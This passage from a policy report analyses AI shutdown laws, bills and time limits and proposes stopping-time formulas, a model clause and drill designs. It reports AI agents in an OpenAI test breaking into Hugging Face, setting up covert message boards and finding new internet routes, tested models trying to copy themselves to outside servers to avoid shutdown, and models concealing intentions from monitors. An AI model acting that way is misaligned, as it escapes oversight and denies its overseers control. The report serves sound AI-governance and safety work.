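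The American limit may be longer partly because platforms have more to do. In the EU, an official has already decided that the material is illegal, and the host only has to carry out the order. An American platform receives a request from a member of the public and must decide whether it is valid. But the 48-hour limit offers little protection against rapid copying, and a victim has to send a separate request to each platform where the image appears.

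The FTC does not appear to have published figures on how many platforms meet the limit.

### Do short limits remove lawful material?

Critics of both laws fear that platforms will delete lawful material to meet a deadline. Experts warn that the American law could make censorship easier and may do little for victims, according to an article from The Verge reposted on thevergetoday.pages.dev (2026).

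The TAKE IT DOWN Act's incentives support this concern. A platform risks a penalty if it leaves up an unlawful image, but the act protects it from liability if it removes a lawful one in good faith. Suppose a moderator thinks a reported image has only a 5% chance of being unlawful. The expected penalty for leaving it up is about $2,650, and most platforms would lose far less by deleting one post. A longer limit would give the moderator more time to check, but it wouldn't change this imbalance.

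The EU's fundamental-rights agency (FRA) found, based on research and interviews with experts, that moderation by authorities and platforms can disproportionately affect Muslims and Arabic speakers, while far-right content often receives less scrutiny. This finding concerns how people choose what to remove, so it is not direct evidence that the one-hour limit causes mistakes. However, the limit does give hosts little time to question an order before obeying it.

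### The four duties compared

| Duty | What starts the period | Basis of the number | Who can order the stop | How compliance is recorded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pipeline valves: 30 minutes | The operator identifies a rupture | What operators could manage, after a compromise | The operator decides for itself | Drills for manual valves; review after an accident |
| Driverless cars: 2 minutes | The company receives an emergency message | No clear derivation; short enough to matter to an ambulance | Local emergency officials | Electronic message; incident details to the DMV |
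| EU terrorist content: 1 hour | The host receives an order | Speed of harm, according to the Commission | National authorities | The host tells the authority when it removed the material |
| US intimate images: 48 hours | The platform receives a valid request | No clear derivation | The person shown, or someone acting for them | The platform's own records; complaints to the FTC |

None of these limits covers the time before anyone notices the harm. The pipeline limit also leaves out most of the time spent deciding, which accounted for nearly all of the delay at Marshall. The driverless-car and EU limits start when a message arrives, so the company and the official can both prove when the time began. A platform in the United States can dispute whether a request was valid, and a pipeline operator can dispute when it had identified a rupture.

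Letting more people order a stop makes an early stop more likely, but it also increases the risk of mistaken or abusive orders. The EU lets only public authorities give the order and gives hosts little time to comply. The United States lets anyone shown in an image make a request, so victims don't have to convince an official first, but platforms have to catch false claims. Pipeline operators don't need an outside order to shut down. They know their own systems best, but they have a reason to wait because they bear the cost of an unnecessary shutdown.

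The FTC advises platforms to be ready to demonstrate compliance, for example by giving victims a tracking number for each request. Pipeline operators must produce evidence before an accident. Those that rely on manual valves must hold a drill at least once a year on a randomly chosen valve, under simulated worst-case conditions. Closing the valve a quarter of the way is normally enough, so the drill doesn't have to cut off customers. If a drill fails, the operator has seven days to put in place another way to shut off the flow and 12 months to fix its response.

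After a real rupture, the operator must analyse how long it took to detect the rupture, identify it and close the valves, and a senior executive must sign the summary. The operator keeps these records for the life of the pipeline, so an inspector can check how long identification took, which the 30-minute limit does not cover.

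## What do AI laws and bills say about how quickly a system must be stopped?

AI laws and bills usually require a company to stop a dangerous system "immediately", "promptly" or "as soon as practicable", and rarely set a deadline in minutes or hours. The nearest thing to a deadline in the EU's AI Act is a limit of 15 working days for obeying an authority's order. Two bills in the US Congress would let a cabinet secretary order a company to shut down a model, but neither sets a general deadline for doing so.

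### The EU AI Act: a stop button and two duties to act

Article 14 of the AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can interrupt them with a "stop" button or a similar procedure that brings the system to a halt in a safe state. Cutting off software that balances the load on a power grid, for example, might cause a blackout, so the provider would have to design a handover to human operators or to a simpler program.

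Article 14 sets no limit on the time between pressing the button and the halt. It also doesn't oblige anyone to press it. Two other articles contain the duty to act:

- Under Article 20, a provider that has reason to consider that its system breaks the Act's rules must "immediately" correct, withdraw, disable or recall it.
- Under Article 26(5), a deployer must suspend a system if it has reason to consider that using it as instructed may put health, safety or fundamental rights at risk. It must also inform the provider or distributor and the authority "without undue delay".

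Suppose an ambulance dispatcher notices that the software has been ranking heart attacks below sprained ankles. The ambulance service, as the deployer, must stop using the software, and can do so within minutes if its staff can still rank calls by hand. The provider's duty depends on whether the software breaks a rule, such as the one on accuracy. If the software complies with every rule but still causes harm that nobody foresaw, Article 20 requires the provider to investigate immediately and inform the authorities, but it doesn't expressly require a halt.

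Article 79 sets the limit of 15 working days. If an authority finds that a system that presents a risk doesn't comply, it must order the company to correct, withdraw or recall the system. The authority chooses the deadline, so it could demand a halt within an hour, but it can't allow more than 15 working days. Under Article 73, up to 22 days can pass between a provider becoming aware of an incident and official action. If that action were an order with the longest permitted deadline, the company would have to comply within 43 days of becoming aware, ignoring public holidays. Article 20 would still have required it to act much earlier.

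Article 93 lets the Commission request that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model. The article sets no deadline, and the Commission may first hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider. This power is already in force, unlike the duties on high-risk systems.

### Could the duty to preserve evidence delay a fix?

Article 73(6) requires a provider to inform the authorities before any investigation that could obscure the causes of an incident. A cautious lawyer might read this as a reason to leave a faulty system alone until the report is sent.

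But the rule restricts only investigations, not switching a system off, and a provider can lift the restriction by informing the authorities, without waiting for their approval. If a system keeps learning while it runs, stopping it protects the evidence, because continued operation changes the model.

It is less clear whether a repair counts as an investigation. If an engineer rolls the ambulance software back to last month's version and heart attacks return to the top of the list, the engineer has both fixed the fault and learned something about its cause. An authority could call that an investigation. The provider can avoid the problem by switching the software off, saving a copy of the faulty version with its logs, and telling the authority before testing a repair. This delays the repair but not the stop. The delay is a small problem for a recruitment tool, but a larger one for a system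 that a hospital cannot do without for an afternoon.

### SB 1047: a shutdown duty that California vetoed

In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill covering AI models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations at a cost of more than $100 million. According to the text in AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), a developer had to be able to "promptly enact a full shutdown" before it began training such a model. A full shutdown meant stopping the training, the model itself and every derivative of it that the developer controlled. The developer also had to consider whether a shutdown could disrupt critical infrastructure.

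The bill did not define "promptly" or require developers to set a time limit for shutdown. It did require a written safety protocol that described in detail when the developer would shut the model down, with requirements specific enough for an outsider to check. If a developer had written "within five minutes of an alarm" into its protocol, outside auditors could have checked whether it met that limit in the annual audits due to start in 2026.

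Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. He agreed with the bill's author that the state "cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe", according to his veto message, quoted in a California State Assembly analysis. But he objected that the bill singled out models by their size and cost without considering how risky their uses were. SB 53, which he signed a year later, requires incident reports but no shutdown capability.

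### The AI Kill Switch Act

Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, the Texas Republican behind the AI Incident Reporting Act, introduced a federal version, the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), in the U.S. House of Representatives on 23 July 2026, days after OpenAI disclosed its role in the Hugging Face intrusion. The bill would cover companies that offer an AI system to others through a hosted service or similar channel, if they earn at least $500 million a year from it and the computing power used to develop it would cost more than $100 million at market prices.

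A covered company would have to maintain the technical capability to do four things:

1. stop inference, which means stopping the model from running and producing output
2. end all users' access
3. suspend particular accounts, users or patterns of use that pose a risk
4. shut the system down

The Department of Homeland Security would write the detailed rules within 90 days of enactment. It would have to consider requiring a graduated response, in which a company might slow the model down, disable one capability, or move customers to an earlier version before shutting everything off. The department would have 180 days to publish voluntary shutdown standards, so companies could be under the duty for three months before seeing the advice on how to meet it.

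The Secretary of Homeland Security could order any of the four actions after determining that a "covered incident" has occurred. The Secretary would act through the director of CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, and first consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. Four kinds of event count, as long as they happen outside "red-teaming or other structured testing":

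- sabotage of, or interference with, a lawful instruction to shut the system down
- unintended conduct by the system that causes at least ten deaths or $100 million in economic damage
- the system's concealment of a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism
- a "loss-of-control scenario", in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator didn't intend

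The bill contains many numbers but no deadline for stopping a system. A company that receives an order must preserve the model's weights and operating data, notify users and confirm to the Secretary that it has carried out the order, all "as soon as practicable". The bill also does not limit how long the Secretary may take to decide. It would not itself require a company to use its shutdown switch before an order arrives, although the department's rules on graduated response might.

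The damage threshold could delay a shutdown order. Suppose a faulty model starts sending customers' payments to the wrong accounts at 9:00, at a rate of $1 million a minute, and nothing else about the fault meets the definition. The Secretary may not make the determination until 10:40, when losses reach $100 million. If the consultation and the order take another three hours, the company will have lost $280 million of its customers' money by the time the order arrives. If the model were pursuing a goal of its own, the Secretary would not have to wait for losses to reach the threshold.

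Penalties could reach $2 million a day for most violations and $20 million a day for breaches of the emergency-order provisions. Because the penalties are set per day, a company that obeys an hour late risks the same maximum as one that is 23 hours late. Very large companies might find it cheaper to disobey. A complete shutdown would cost a company with $20 billion in annual revenue from its models about $55 million a day, almost three times the maximum penalty. The Attorney General could also ask a court to enforce the order, which is probably the stronger threat.

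Another clause weakens the duty further. A violation that results from a "technical defect" doesn't count if the company corrects the defect within 30 days of discovering it. If a company received a shutdown order and its switch failed because of a software fault, the company could argue that it had 30 days to repair the switch.

### The FRONTIER Act: an order with its own deadline

Jay Obernolte's FRONTIER Act comes closer to setting a time limit. The bill is H.R. 9925, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). The text before the U.S. House of Representatives would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict the development, deployment or internal use of a frontier model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". Each order would take effect as soon as the developer received it and would have to include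 a timeline for compliance. The Secretary could therefore set a deadline of 30 minutes in one order and ten days in another.

Companies would have several chances to object, most of them after the stop:

- The Secretary can issue a provisional order on a preliminary determination, before completing the written findings. The developer normally gets notice and a chance to fix the problem first, but not if the danger is too close.
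- The developer has ten days to ask for a hearing, and the Secretary then has 30 days to hold it and decide.
- The provisional order lapses after 45 days at the latest. A developer that asks for a hearing on day ten may wait until day 40 for the decision, which leaves the Secretary five days to issue a final order.
- A final order lasts 90 days and the Secretary can renew it. Courts can review final orders but, apart from constitutional claims, not provisional ones.

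Violating an order could cost $10 million a day, half the maximum in the Kill Switch Act. But anyone who wilfully violates an order, or directs someone else to, could also go to prison for up to ten years, a penalty a company can't treat as a business expense.

The process leading to an order is much slower than the order itself. The bill would require the largest developers to hire independent verification organisations, which are licensed private bodies that assess their safety measures. An organisation that finds an imminent catastrophic risk must refer the matter to the Secretary as soon as practicable and within 72 hours. The bill sets no deadline for the Secretary's decision.

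The FRONTIER Act also contains little on escapes from test environments. After the Hugging Face intrusion, Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat, wanted to add language on containing models, Kelley reported in August (2026, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*). Eleven AI bills had cleared committee by mid-September, but none had reached the House floor (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Sponsors will have to reintroduce any bill that both chambers have not passed by the end of this Congress on 3 January 2027.

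### June 2026: stopping two models with an export law

The US government has already caused two advanced models to be suspended without any of these powers. In June 2026, Commerce Department export controls made new Anthropic models temporarily unavailable, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need kill switch under new bipartisan bill* (2026). Anthropic suspended the models for all its users. In the Office of Congressman Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), Lieu and Moran identify the models as Mythos 5 and Fable 5 and say the department had to "awkwardly use an export law" because of the models' hacking abilities.

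The sponsors do not say what time the order was issued or what time access ended, so their account doesn't show how quickly a large developer can carry out such an order. The government was acting on what the models could do, not on an incident, so there was no harmful action from which to measure the full stopping time. Even exact times would show only the last part of it, from the order to the end of access.

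The suspension shows that Anthropic could cut off its customers, which is the second of the four capabilities in the Kill Switch Act. It is not evidence that a company can halt a model running inside its own systems, as OpenAI would have needed to do in the Hugging Face intrusion. Cutting off the public would have changed nothing there, because the agents were running in OpenAI's own test.

Lieu and Moran present their bill as an answer to both episodes, but it fits neither well. The Hugging Face intrusion began in a test. Tom's Hardware's *Bipartisan bill would require kill switches on the most powerful AI models* points out that an identical event would not appear to trigger the emergency power, because the bill excludes structured testing. The department could counter that the bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, and that an agent that has broken into another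 company is no longer in one. But the bill does not define "other structured testing", and OpenAI could have argued that its test was still running.

The Anthropic models fit even less well, because having dangerous skills is not a covered incident. The Secretary could not have ordered a shutdown in June unless one of the models had also hidden something, resisted control or caused damage.

The FRONTIER Act would make its own procedure the only way for any federal official, including the President, to restrict a frontier model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. Under the bill, the department could have acted against the Anthropic models if their abilities amounted to such a risk. The export law, the improvised tool that the government used in June, would no longer have been available for that purpose, though a single procedure also protects companies from improvised orders. Anthropic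 has proposed a similar bill, with triggers of 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. According to the headline of Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s proposed AI safety bill*, that bill would in effect make the Commerce Department the only agency able to stop a model.

### California's recommendations and the SAFE AI Act

Two years after vetoing a bill with a shutdown duty, Newsom returned to the idea in an order of 18 September 2026, which revived parts of that bill (Kuang, 2026, *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*). *Executive Order N-9-26* (State of California, 2026) gave the Government Operations Agency until 16 November to advise on several changes to state law. One was a "kill switch" for frontier models, which an independent verification organisation would continually check for effectiveness. Another was a wider definition of critical safety incidents that would include the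 recent losses of control.

The agency's recommendations, released on 18 November, would require companies to develop verified protocols for containing risks and shutting down their models, and would let the state order an "immediate shutdown" in an emergency, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). The state could also cap the use of AI to design more powerful successors. The agency had consulted the Office of Emergency Services and four outside experts.

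Companies would have to test the containment protocol, which would work at several levels so that they could restrict a model before shutting it down completely. A shutdown order would take effect before a court reviewed it. Developers would report incidents within 48 hours, or 24 hours for an imminent catastrophic risk, whereas SB 53 now allows 15 days for most incidents. The recommendations set reporting limits in hours but leave others to define "immediate". A verifier certifying that a shutdown protocol works will need a limit in seconds or minutes to test it against, so the recommendations may produce a time limit in practice even if the legislature never writes one.

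California has until 1 May 2027 just to publish the criteria for verification organisations. The shutdown power needs a new law, and Governor Gavin Newsom leaves office in January 2027, so his successor would decide whether to sign it.

The FRONTIER Act could also interfere with California's plan. It would bar states from imposing new obligations on AI developers for transparency, outside verification and incident reporting, but this ban does not list shutdown powers. Read literally, it would let California require a shutdown switch and order a company to use it, but not require an independent body to check that it works.

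A day after California published its recommendations, Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer released the outline of a third federal bill, the SAFE AI Act. It would include emergency powers to halt models that pose what Jacobs called "a serious and immediate danger" (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). Unlike the FRONTIER Act, it would let states adopt stronger protections. The sponsors were still seeking advice on the bill's text in November, so a time limit for stopping a model could still be added.

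| Law or proposal | Who can order a stop | Trigger | Time allowed for the stop | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | National authority or AI Office | Risk and non-compliance | Set by the authority, at most 15 working days; "immediately" for a provider without an order | In practice from December 2027 |
| SB 1047 (California) | No separate shutdown order in the capability duty | Conditions in the developer's own protocol | Capability to stop "promptly" | Vetoed in 2024 |
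| AI Kill Switch Act (US) | Secretary of Homeland Security | A covered incident has occurred | None stated; confirmation "as soon as practicable" | Bill |
| FRONTIER Act (US) | Secretary of Commerce | Imminent catastrophic risk | Set in each order | Bill |
| California's recommendations | The state | Emergency | "Immediate" | Advice to the governor |
| SAFE AI Act (US) | Not yet specified | Serious and immediate danger | Not yet specified | Outline |

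### Triggers and due process

Most of these proposals depend on an official recognising a catastrophe before it is complete. Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers*, a commentary for corporate risk managers, objects that a law can authorise a shutdown in a sentence, but the harder questions are what evidence triggers it, who may act and whether anyone has tested the procedure. The bill texts support this objection. The FRONTIER Act defines an imminent catastrophic risk as a "present or impending" one, which gives an official nothing measurable to look for. The Kill Switch Act's triggers are more concrete, but a model that successfully conceals its intentions from a monitoring system will not set off that system's alarm.

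Lieu says the government needs "clear authority and process" for shutting down rogue models, and the June episode supports him. His bill creates a process, but mostly for the period after the order. A company has 48 hours to petition for reconsideration, and petitioning doesn't suspend the order. The Secretary then has five days to respond, and if the Secretary doesn't, the petition is denied. A company that files at the last moment may therefore wait seven days for an answer with its model switched off. For a company with $20 billion in annual revenue, a mistaken order covering everything it sells would mean about $384 million in lost revenue over those seven days.

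TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI* (2026) raises the concern that a shutdown would also make it hard for businesses that depend on the model to keep operating. The bill partly addresses this by requiring the department to consider the risk to critical infrastructure and the option of moving customers to a backup or an earlier version. Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, which supports the bill, argues that companies able to shut down their agents "will ship faster" and win more customers. That may be true of a company's own ability to shut down its agents, but it is harder to argue that the government's power to order a shutdown would have the same effect.

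When harm grows by the minute, it is probably right to review an order to stop the system only after it takes effect, since most of the fast cases would be over before even a one-day hearing ended. This is easier to defend if the first order is narrow and short. A ten-minute pause of one capability needs less justification than a 45-day suspension of a whole model, but none of the texts requires more legal process for a longer stop.

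### Copies that the developer doesn't control

A shutdown order works only on computers that its recipient controls. Some developers publish their models' weights, and anyone who has downloaded them can keep running the model after the developer switches off its own servers. SB 1047 reflected this limit by confining a full shutdown to models and derivatives "controlled by a developer".

The Kill Switch Act mostly leaves out open-weight models. It covers companies that provide access through a hosted service or "other similar mechanism", and a plain download is arguably neither. The department would have to consider how companies release their weights when it updates the definitions each year, so it could try to bring open-weight developers under the Act. But those developers would still be unable to shut down copies running on other people's computers.

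Unless it says otherwise, an order under the FRONTIER Act also covers modified versions of the model and later models trained largely on its outputs. But the order binds only the developer, its affiliates and successors, and people who knowingly act together with them. A company that downloaded the weights months earlier and has no connection with the developer could probably keep using them.

The same limit applies to closed models if they escape. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute supports the Kill Switch Act partly because advanced models in controlled tests tried to copy themselves onto outside servers to avoid a shutdown. If one succeeded, its developer could pass every test of the four required capabilities and still be unable to stop the copy. The developer would have to stop the model before its weights reached an outside server.

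## How could a time limit for stopping an AI system be written and tested?

To set a time limit for stopping an AI system, a legislator needs to know how much harm the law will allow (the permitted loss) and how fast the system could cause it. The harm done before the system stops must not exceed the permitted loss. The formulas, worked cases and model clause below are original to this report and derived from that rule. None of the AI laws and bills described so far contains them.

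Security specialists have long reasoned in a similar way. Winn Schwartau uses the formula P > D + R, meaning that protection must hold for longer than it takes to detect a break-in and react to it. In his example of a jewellery shop, detection and reaction take 121 seconds, so the window would have to withstand robbers for longer than that. A US military handbook, *MIL-HDBK-1013/1A*, advises that a site's barriers should delay an intruder for as long as the guards need to respond.

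Both assume that no harm occurs until the barriers fail. An AI system that sends payments to the wrong accounts causes harm from its first action, so a rule for such systems also has to state how much harm is acceptable.

### Steady harm, spreading harm and single acts

If harm builds up at a constant rate, the limit is a simple division:

longest stopping time = permitted loss ÷ harm per minute

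Knight Capital lost about $10.2 million a minute. If the permitted loss had been $10 million, its software would have had to stop within about 59 seconds. That time has to cover detecting the problem, deciding to stop and shutting the software down. If the monitoring system takes ten seconds to raise an alarm and the shutdown takes five, a person has 44 seconds to decide. That is long enough to press a button but not to work out which program is at fault, as Knight's technicians were trying to do. A 59-second limit therefore only works if staff have instructions to stop the software before they diagnose the fault.

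The formula should use the highest rate the system can reach. Knight's failed repair activated the faulty function on seven more servers, so the rate probably rose during the incident. If the rate had doubled, the limit would have fallen to 29 seconds.

Harm that spreads from machine to machine needs a different formula:

longest stopping time = doubling time × log₂(permitted size ÷ starting size)

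The logarithm is the number of times the outbreak can double before it reaches the permitted size. Going from one machine to 1,000 takes just under ten doublings. The Slammer worm initially doubled every 8.5 seconds, so a limit of 1,000 machines would have allowed about 85 seconds to stop it. If the monitoring system had detected the worm only at 100 machines, 56 of those seconds would already have passed.

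A legislator who finds 85 seconds impractical would gain little time by permitting more damage. Raising the limit tenfold, to 10,000 infected machines, adds only 28 seconds, whereas if harm accumulates at a steady rate, permitting ten times the loss allows ten times as long. Slowing the spread adds much more time. If a cap on outgoing connections made each infected machine find new targets 60 times more slowly, the doubling time would rise to 8.5 minutes and the time limit to about 85 minutes.

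Neither formula helps if a single act does more harm than the law permits. The agent that deleted PocketOS's database needed one command and nine seconds, so there was no time for a person to respond. The law then has to require a control that works before the act is complete:

- **Prior approval:** A person confirms the command before the system carries it out. This costs staff time, and someone who approves hundreds of requests a day may stop reading them.
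- **Delayed execution:** The system waits before carrying out the command, as the hosting company Railway now does for 48 hours. The founder of PocketOS noticed the deletion within ten minutes, so even a one-hour delay would have saved his data.
- **A rate limit:** The system may delete only a set amount in a given time, such as 1% of a customer's records an hour. This works only if the host can divide the act into parts. A cap on the number of commands would not have helped PocketOS, because one command deleted everything.

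### Capping the rate instead of the time

The first formula also works in reverse. If a company knows how long it needs to stop a system, it can calculate how fast the system may be allowed to act:

highest permitted rate = permitted loss ÷ stopping time

Suppose a bank's staff need five minutes to detect a fault in its payment software, decide what to do and halt the software. If the permitted loss is $1 million, the software may send no more than $200,000 a minute. The bank can build that cap into the software, so the law doesn't depend on anyone reacting in less than five minutes.

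Slowing an attack to give defenders time is an established idea in computer security. Cyber Defense Magazine gives the example of a company that needs 12 minutes to detect intruders, and suggests limiting bandwidth or keeping the intruders busy in a decoy system for longer than that.

The same calculation can be applied to the stopping times that AI companies already use. OpenAI set one for its own research after the Hugging Face intrusion. According to *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026), the company aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of its monitoring system detecting worrying activity. For the most serious alerts, on-call teams then have another 30 minutes to establish that the alert is false. If they can't, they are expected to pause the activity. On this schedule, the activity could continue for up to an hour after detection, plus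 the time needed to carry out the pause.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) used a longer time limit, asking companies whether they could return a model to an earlier version worldwide within 12 hours.

The table applies a permitted loss of $1 million to each stopping time. The last two rows cover the case where a company stops a system only when its report is due.

| Stopping time | Highest permitted rate | Origin of the time |
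|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | $6 million a minute | Invented automatic stop |
| 5 minutes | $200,000 a minute | Invented human response |
| 1 hour | $16,667 a minute | OpenAI's two half-hour periods |
| 12 hours | $1,389 a minute | Future of Life Institute's survey |
| 24 hours | $694 a minute | NIS2 early warning |
| 15 days | $46 a minute | California's usual reporting limit |

A one-hour limit would be far too long for a fault like Knight's, which would have cost about $613 million in that time. It may be short enough for a slow intrusion. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) estimates that the company's current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before its models breached Hugging Face. The estimate may be too favourable, because OpenAI used the incident to make its monitors better at catching that kind of behaviour. A different kind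 of attack might go unnoticed for longer.

Rate limits also slow legitimate payments. A payroll company that has to send $50 million on the last Friday of the month would need more than four hours under a limit of $200,000 a minute. It could ask for an exemption for payments that a person has checked in advance, but a faulty program might use any such exemption to get around the limit.

The cap also has to specify how a minute is counted. If the software counts payments by the calendar minute, it can send $200,000 in the last second of one minute, $200,000 in each of the next four, and $200,000 at the start of the sixth, for a total of $1.2 million in under five minutes. Applying the cap to the previous 60 seconds at every moment closes most of this gap.

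Payments already in the queue when the system stops also need a margin. If the queue can hold $300,000, only $700,000 of the permitted loss is left for the five minutes before the stop, and the cap falls to $140,000 a minute.

A cap for each agent is not enough if the agents work together. A hundred agents that may each send $200,000 a minute can together send $20 million a minute. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents were supposed to work separately, but they set up a message board and used it to pool their work and computing power. The cap should apply to the combined total for all the agents a company runs.

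### A model clause

In *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, Klaassen and Frazier (2026) criticize current proposals for leaving unclear who triggers a shutdown, what it covers and when it is justified. The clause below is one way to answer those questions. Its numbers are illustrative.

1. Before letting an AI system act without supervision, including in tests, the operator must set a permitted loss for each kind of harm that the system could cause and for all of them together. No permitted loss may exceed the maximum that the authority has published.
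2. The operator must ensure that harmful actions cease before the harm exceeds the permitted loss. The stopping time starts with the first harmful action.
3. After an alert of the highest level, the operator must pause the activity within five minutes, or sooner if paragraph 2 requires it, unless a named employee has recorded evidence that the alert is false.
4. If the harm could exceed the permitted loss before a person can respond, the operator must use an automatic stop, a rate limit, delayed execution or prior approval.
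5. The operator must use the narrowest stop that will end the harm in time, and must bring the system to a safe state that it has defined in advance. Someone outside the team that runs the system must approve the restart.
6. An independent tester must hold unannounced drills under heavy load. At least 95% of them must end within the longest stopping time that paragraph 2 allows. A fault that the operator does not detect counts as a failed drill.
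7. The operator must keep records, in a form that it cannot alter, of the times of the first harmful action, the alert, the decision and the last harmful action.
8. The penalty for exceeding the permitted loss rises with the excess. A failed drill carries no penalty if the operator reports it and corrects the fault within 30 days.

Paragraph 1 gives the authority the final decision on the permitted loss because companies may choose badly on their own, as some brokers have under the US market access rule. For deaths and injuries, the maximum would normally be zero, as it effectively is for a power press, and paragraph 4 would then apply in every case. The total matters because without it a company could divide one risk into ten categories and allow itself $1 million for each.

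Paragraphs 2 and 3 have different starting events. The first harmful action is the right place to start measuring harm, but the company may not know about it at the time. A computer records the time of the alert to the second, so its timing is hard to dispute later.

Paragraph 3 also determines what happens if the staff are unsure. Axios reported that after the alert of 27 June 2026, OpenAI's responders traced the activity to agents using an improvised message board to move through the network, but let the test continue. Paragraph 3 would have required them to pause it, because they had found that the activity was real. OpenAI's new 30-minute rule has the same default.

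The best choice among the options in paragraph 4 depends on the type of harm. An automatic stop suits steady or spreading harm that a sensor can detect, while delayed execution suits a command to delete a database.

One bill in Congress, the AI Kill Switch Act, already includes graded stops (paragraph 5). Its sponsor, Lieu, describes its approach as "restrict first, shut down only when nothing less will do". The technology exists on a small scale. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) describes a product from the software company MuleSoft that can halt a single request, a session, an agent or a whole company account, and then blocks the credentials the agent needs.

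But trying the grades one at a time takes too long if harm is fast. An operator who tries three measures and waits 30 seconds after each to see whether it has worked will take 90 seconds, about half a minute more than Knight's 59-second limit. The clause therefore requires the narrowest stop that will end the harm in time, even if that means stopping a whole service and then restoring the healthy parts.

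The condition on restarting comes from the Hugging Face intrusion. On 4 July the agents' activity caused an outage in one of OpenAI's internal services, and the company opened a security incident the next day. The security team blocked a known weakness, removed exposed credentials and rebuilt the service, which also wiped the agents' message board. The tests then resumed, and by 8 July the agents had found new ways to reach the internet and set up another message board. The people who repaired the service did not know how much the agents had been communicating, although another team at OpenAI had seen some of it in May. An outside reviewer might have asked other teams before approving the restart. OpenAI has since written clearer rules on who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it.

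The penalty in paragraph 8 is meant to penalize each minute of delay, which the AI Kill Switch Act's daily maximum does not do. Suppose the fine is twice any harm above a permitted $1 million. A company that stops its system after $1.1 million of harm pays $200,000, and one that stops after $3 million pays $4 million.

Failed drills need gentler treatment, because companies that expect to be punished for them will arrange easy ones. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) recommends reviewing emergencies without blaming individuals, so that the people closest to an incident are more likely to be honest about it. The U.S. House text of the Kill Switch Act requires the Secretary to consider good faith and voluntary disclosure, among other factors, when setting a fine.

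### What published proposals say about drills

Many people have proposed shutdown drills for AI, but few have said how fast the shutdown should be. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) found no clear thresholds for when a loss of control should trigger an emergency response. It recommends that developers agree on escalation procedures, practise them regularly and prepare containment measures that are "rapid and flexible". *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, asks for exercises, tools that can automatically isolate a machine or return a model to a safe earlier version, and standard playbooks for developers, users and regulators.

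The most specific proposal comes from the campaign group ControlAI. *An AI 'Kill Switch'* suggests shutting down all advanced AI services for five minutes every six months and punishing companies that don't take part. Each service would be off for only ten minutes a year, and the drills would prove that the off switch works and show customers which of their systems depend on these services. But the five minutes is how long the services stay off, not how quickly companies must shut them down. A drill on a known date also doesn't test how long it takes to detect a problem and decide to act, which took up most of the 45 minutes at Knight.

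Bureau of AI's advice to companies comes closer to measuring speed. Bureau of AI tells them to document how each important system can be disabled, who can do it, how long it takes and what else breaks. It also tells them to discuss a scenario around a table first, then hold a live drill if they can, and keep the results, including the failures. A table-top exercise is cheap and can reveal that nobody knows who has the authority to stop a system, but it cannot show how long the system takes to stop.

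Existing assessments of drills mostly record whether one took place. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) checks whether emergency exercises with AI scenarios have taken place since 2024, but does not measure speed. In the Future of Life Institute's survey, the Chinese developer Z.ai ticked every box, including a live drill and a tested worldwide rollback in the past 12 months. OpenAI wrote that it can roll models back rapidly and did so in 2025, after an update made GPT-4o too flattering, but did not say how long the rollback took. Anthropic referred the institute to its published policies. In an earlier version of its policy, Anthropic promised to "run exercises to ensure our readiness for incident scenarios". *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored Anthropic's incident procedures at 50%, partly because they described future plans.

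The companies supplied all the survey answers themselves. The Kill Switch Act would add an outside check, by audit, remote data or inspection, but only after the government had ordered a shutdown and the company had confirmed it, which would be too late to discover that the switch was slow.

### How to run a drill and judge the result

A drill under the model clause would measure the whole stopping time. For example, a tester could run one at the bank with the five-minute response and the cap of $200,000 a minute. At 03:00:00 on a Sunday, without warning the staff on duty, the tester makes the payment software send money to accounts the tester controls. The alarm goes off at 03:00:40, the duty manager orders a halt at 03:04:00, and the last payment leaves at 03:04:35. Detection took 40 seconds, the decision 200 and execution 35. Under the cap, the bank could have lost at most about $917,000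 in those 275 seconds, so it passes. The drill also shows that faster software would hardly help, since a person's decision took nearly three-quarters of the time.

The hour of a drill matters because faults can occur outside office hours, and the July intrusion at Hugging Face spanned a weekend. Heavy load matters because a faulty system may congest the network that carries the stop command, as Slammer's traffic did to many networks in 2003. A shutdown that takes two seconds on an idle test server may take minutes on a busy one. An operator that discovers this in a drill can give the stop command a separate connection.

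The tester should also check whether activity continues after the apparent stop through queued tasks, other copies of the agent or passwords that still work. The stopping time runs until the last harmful action, even if the control panel shows an earlier stop.

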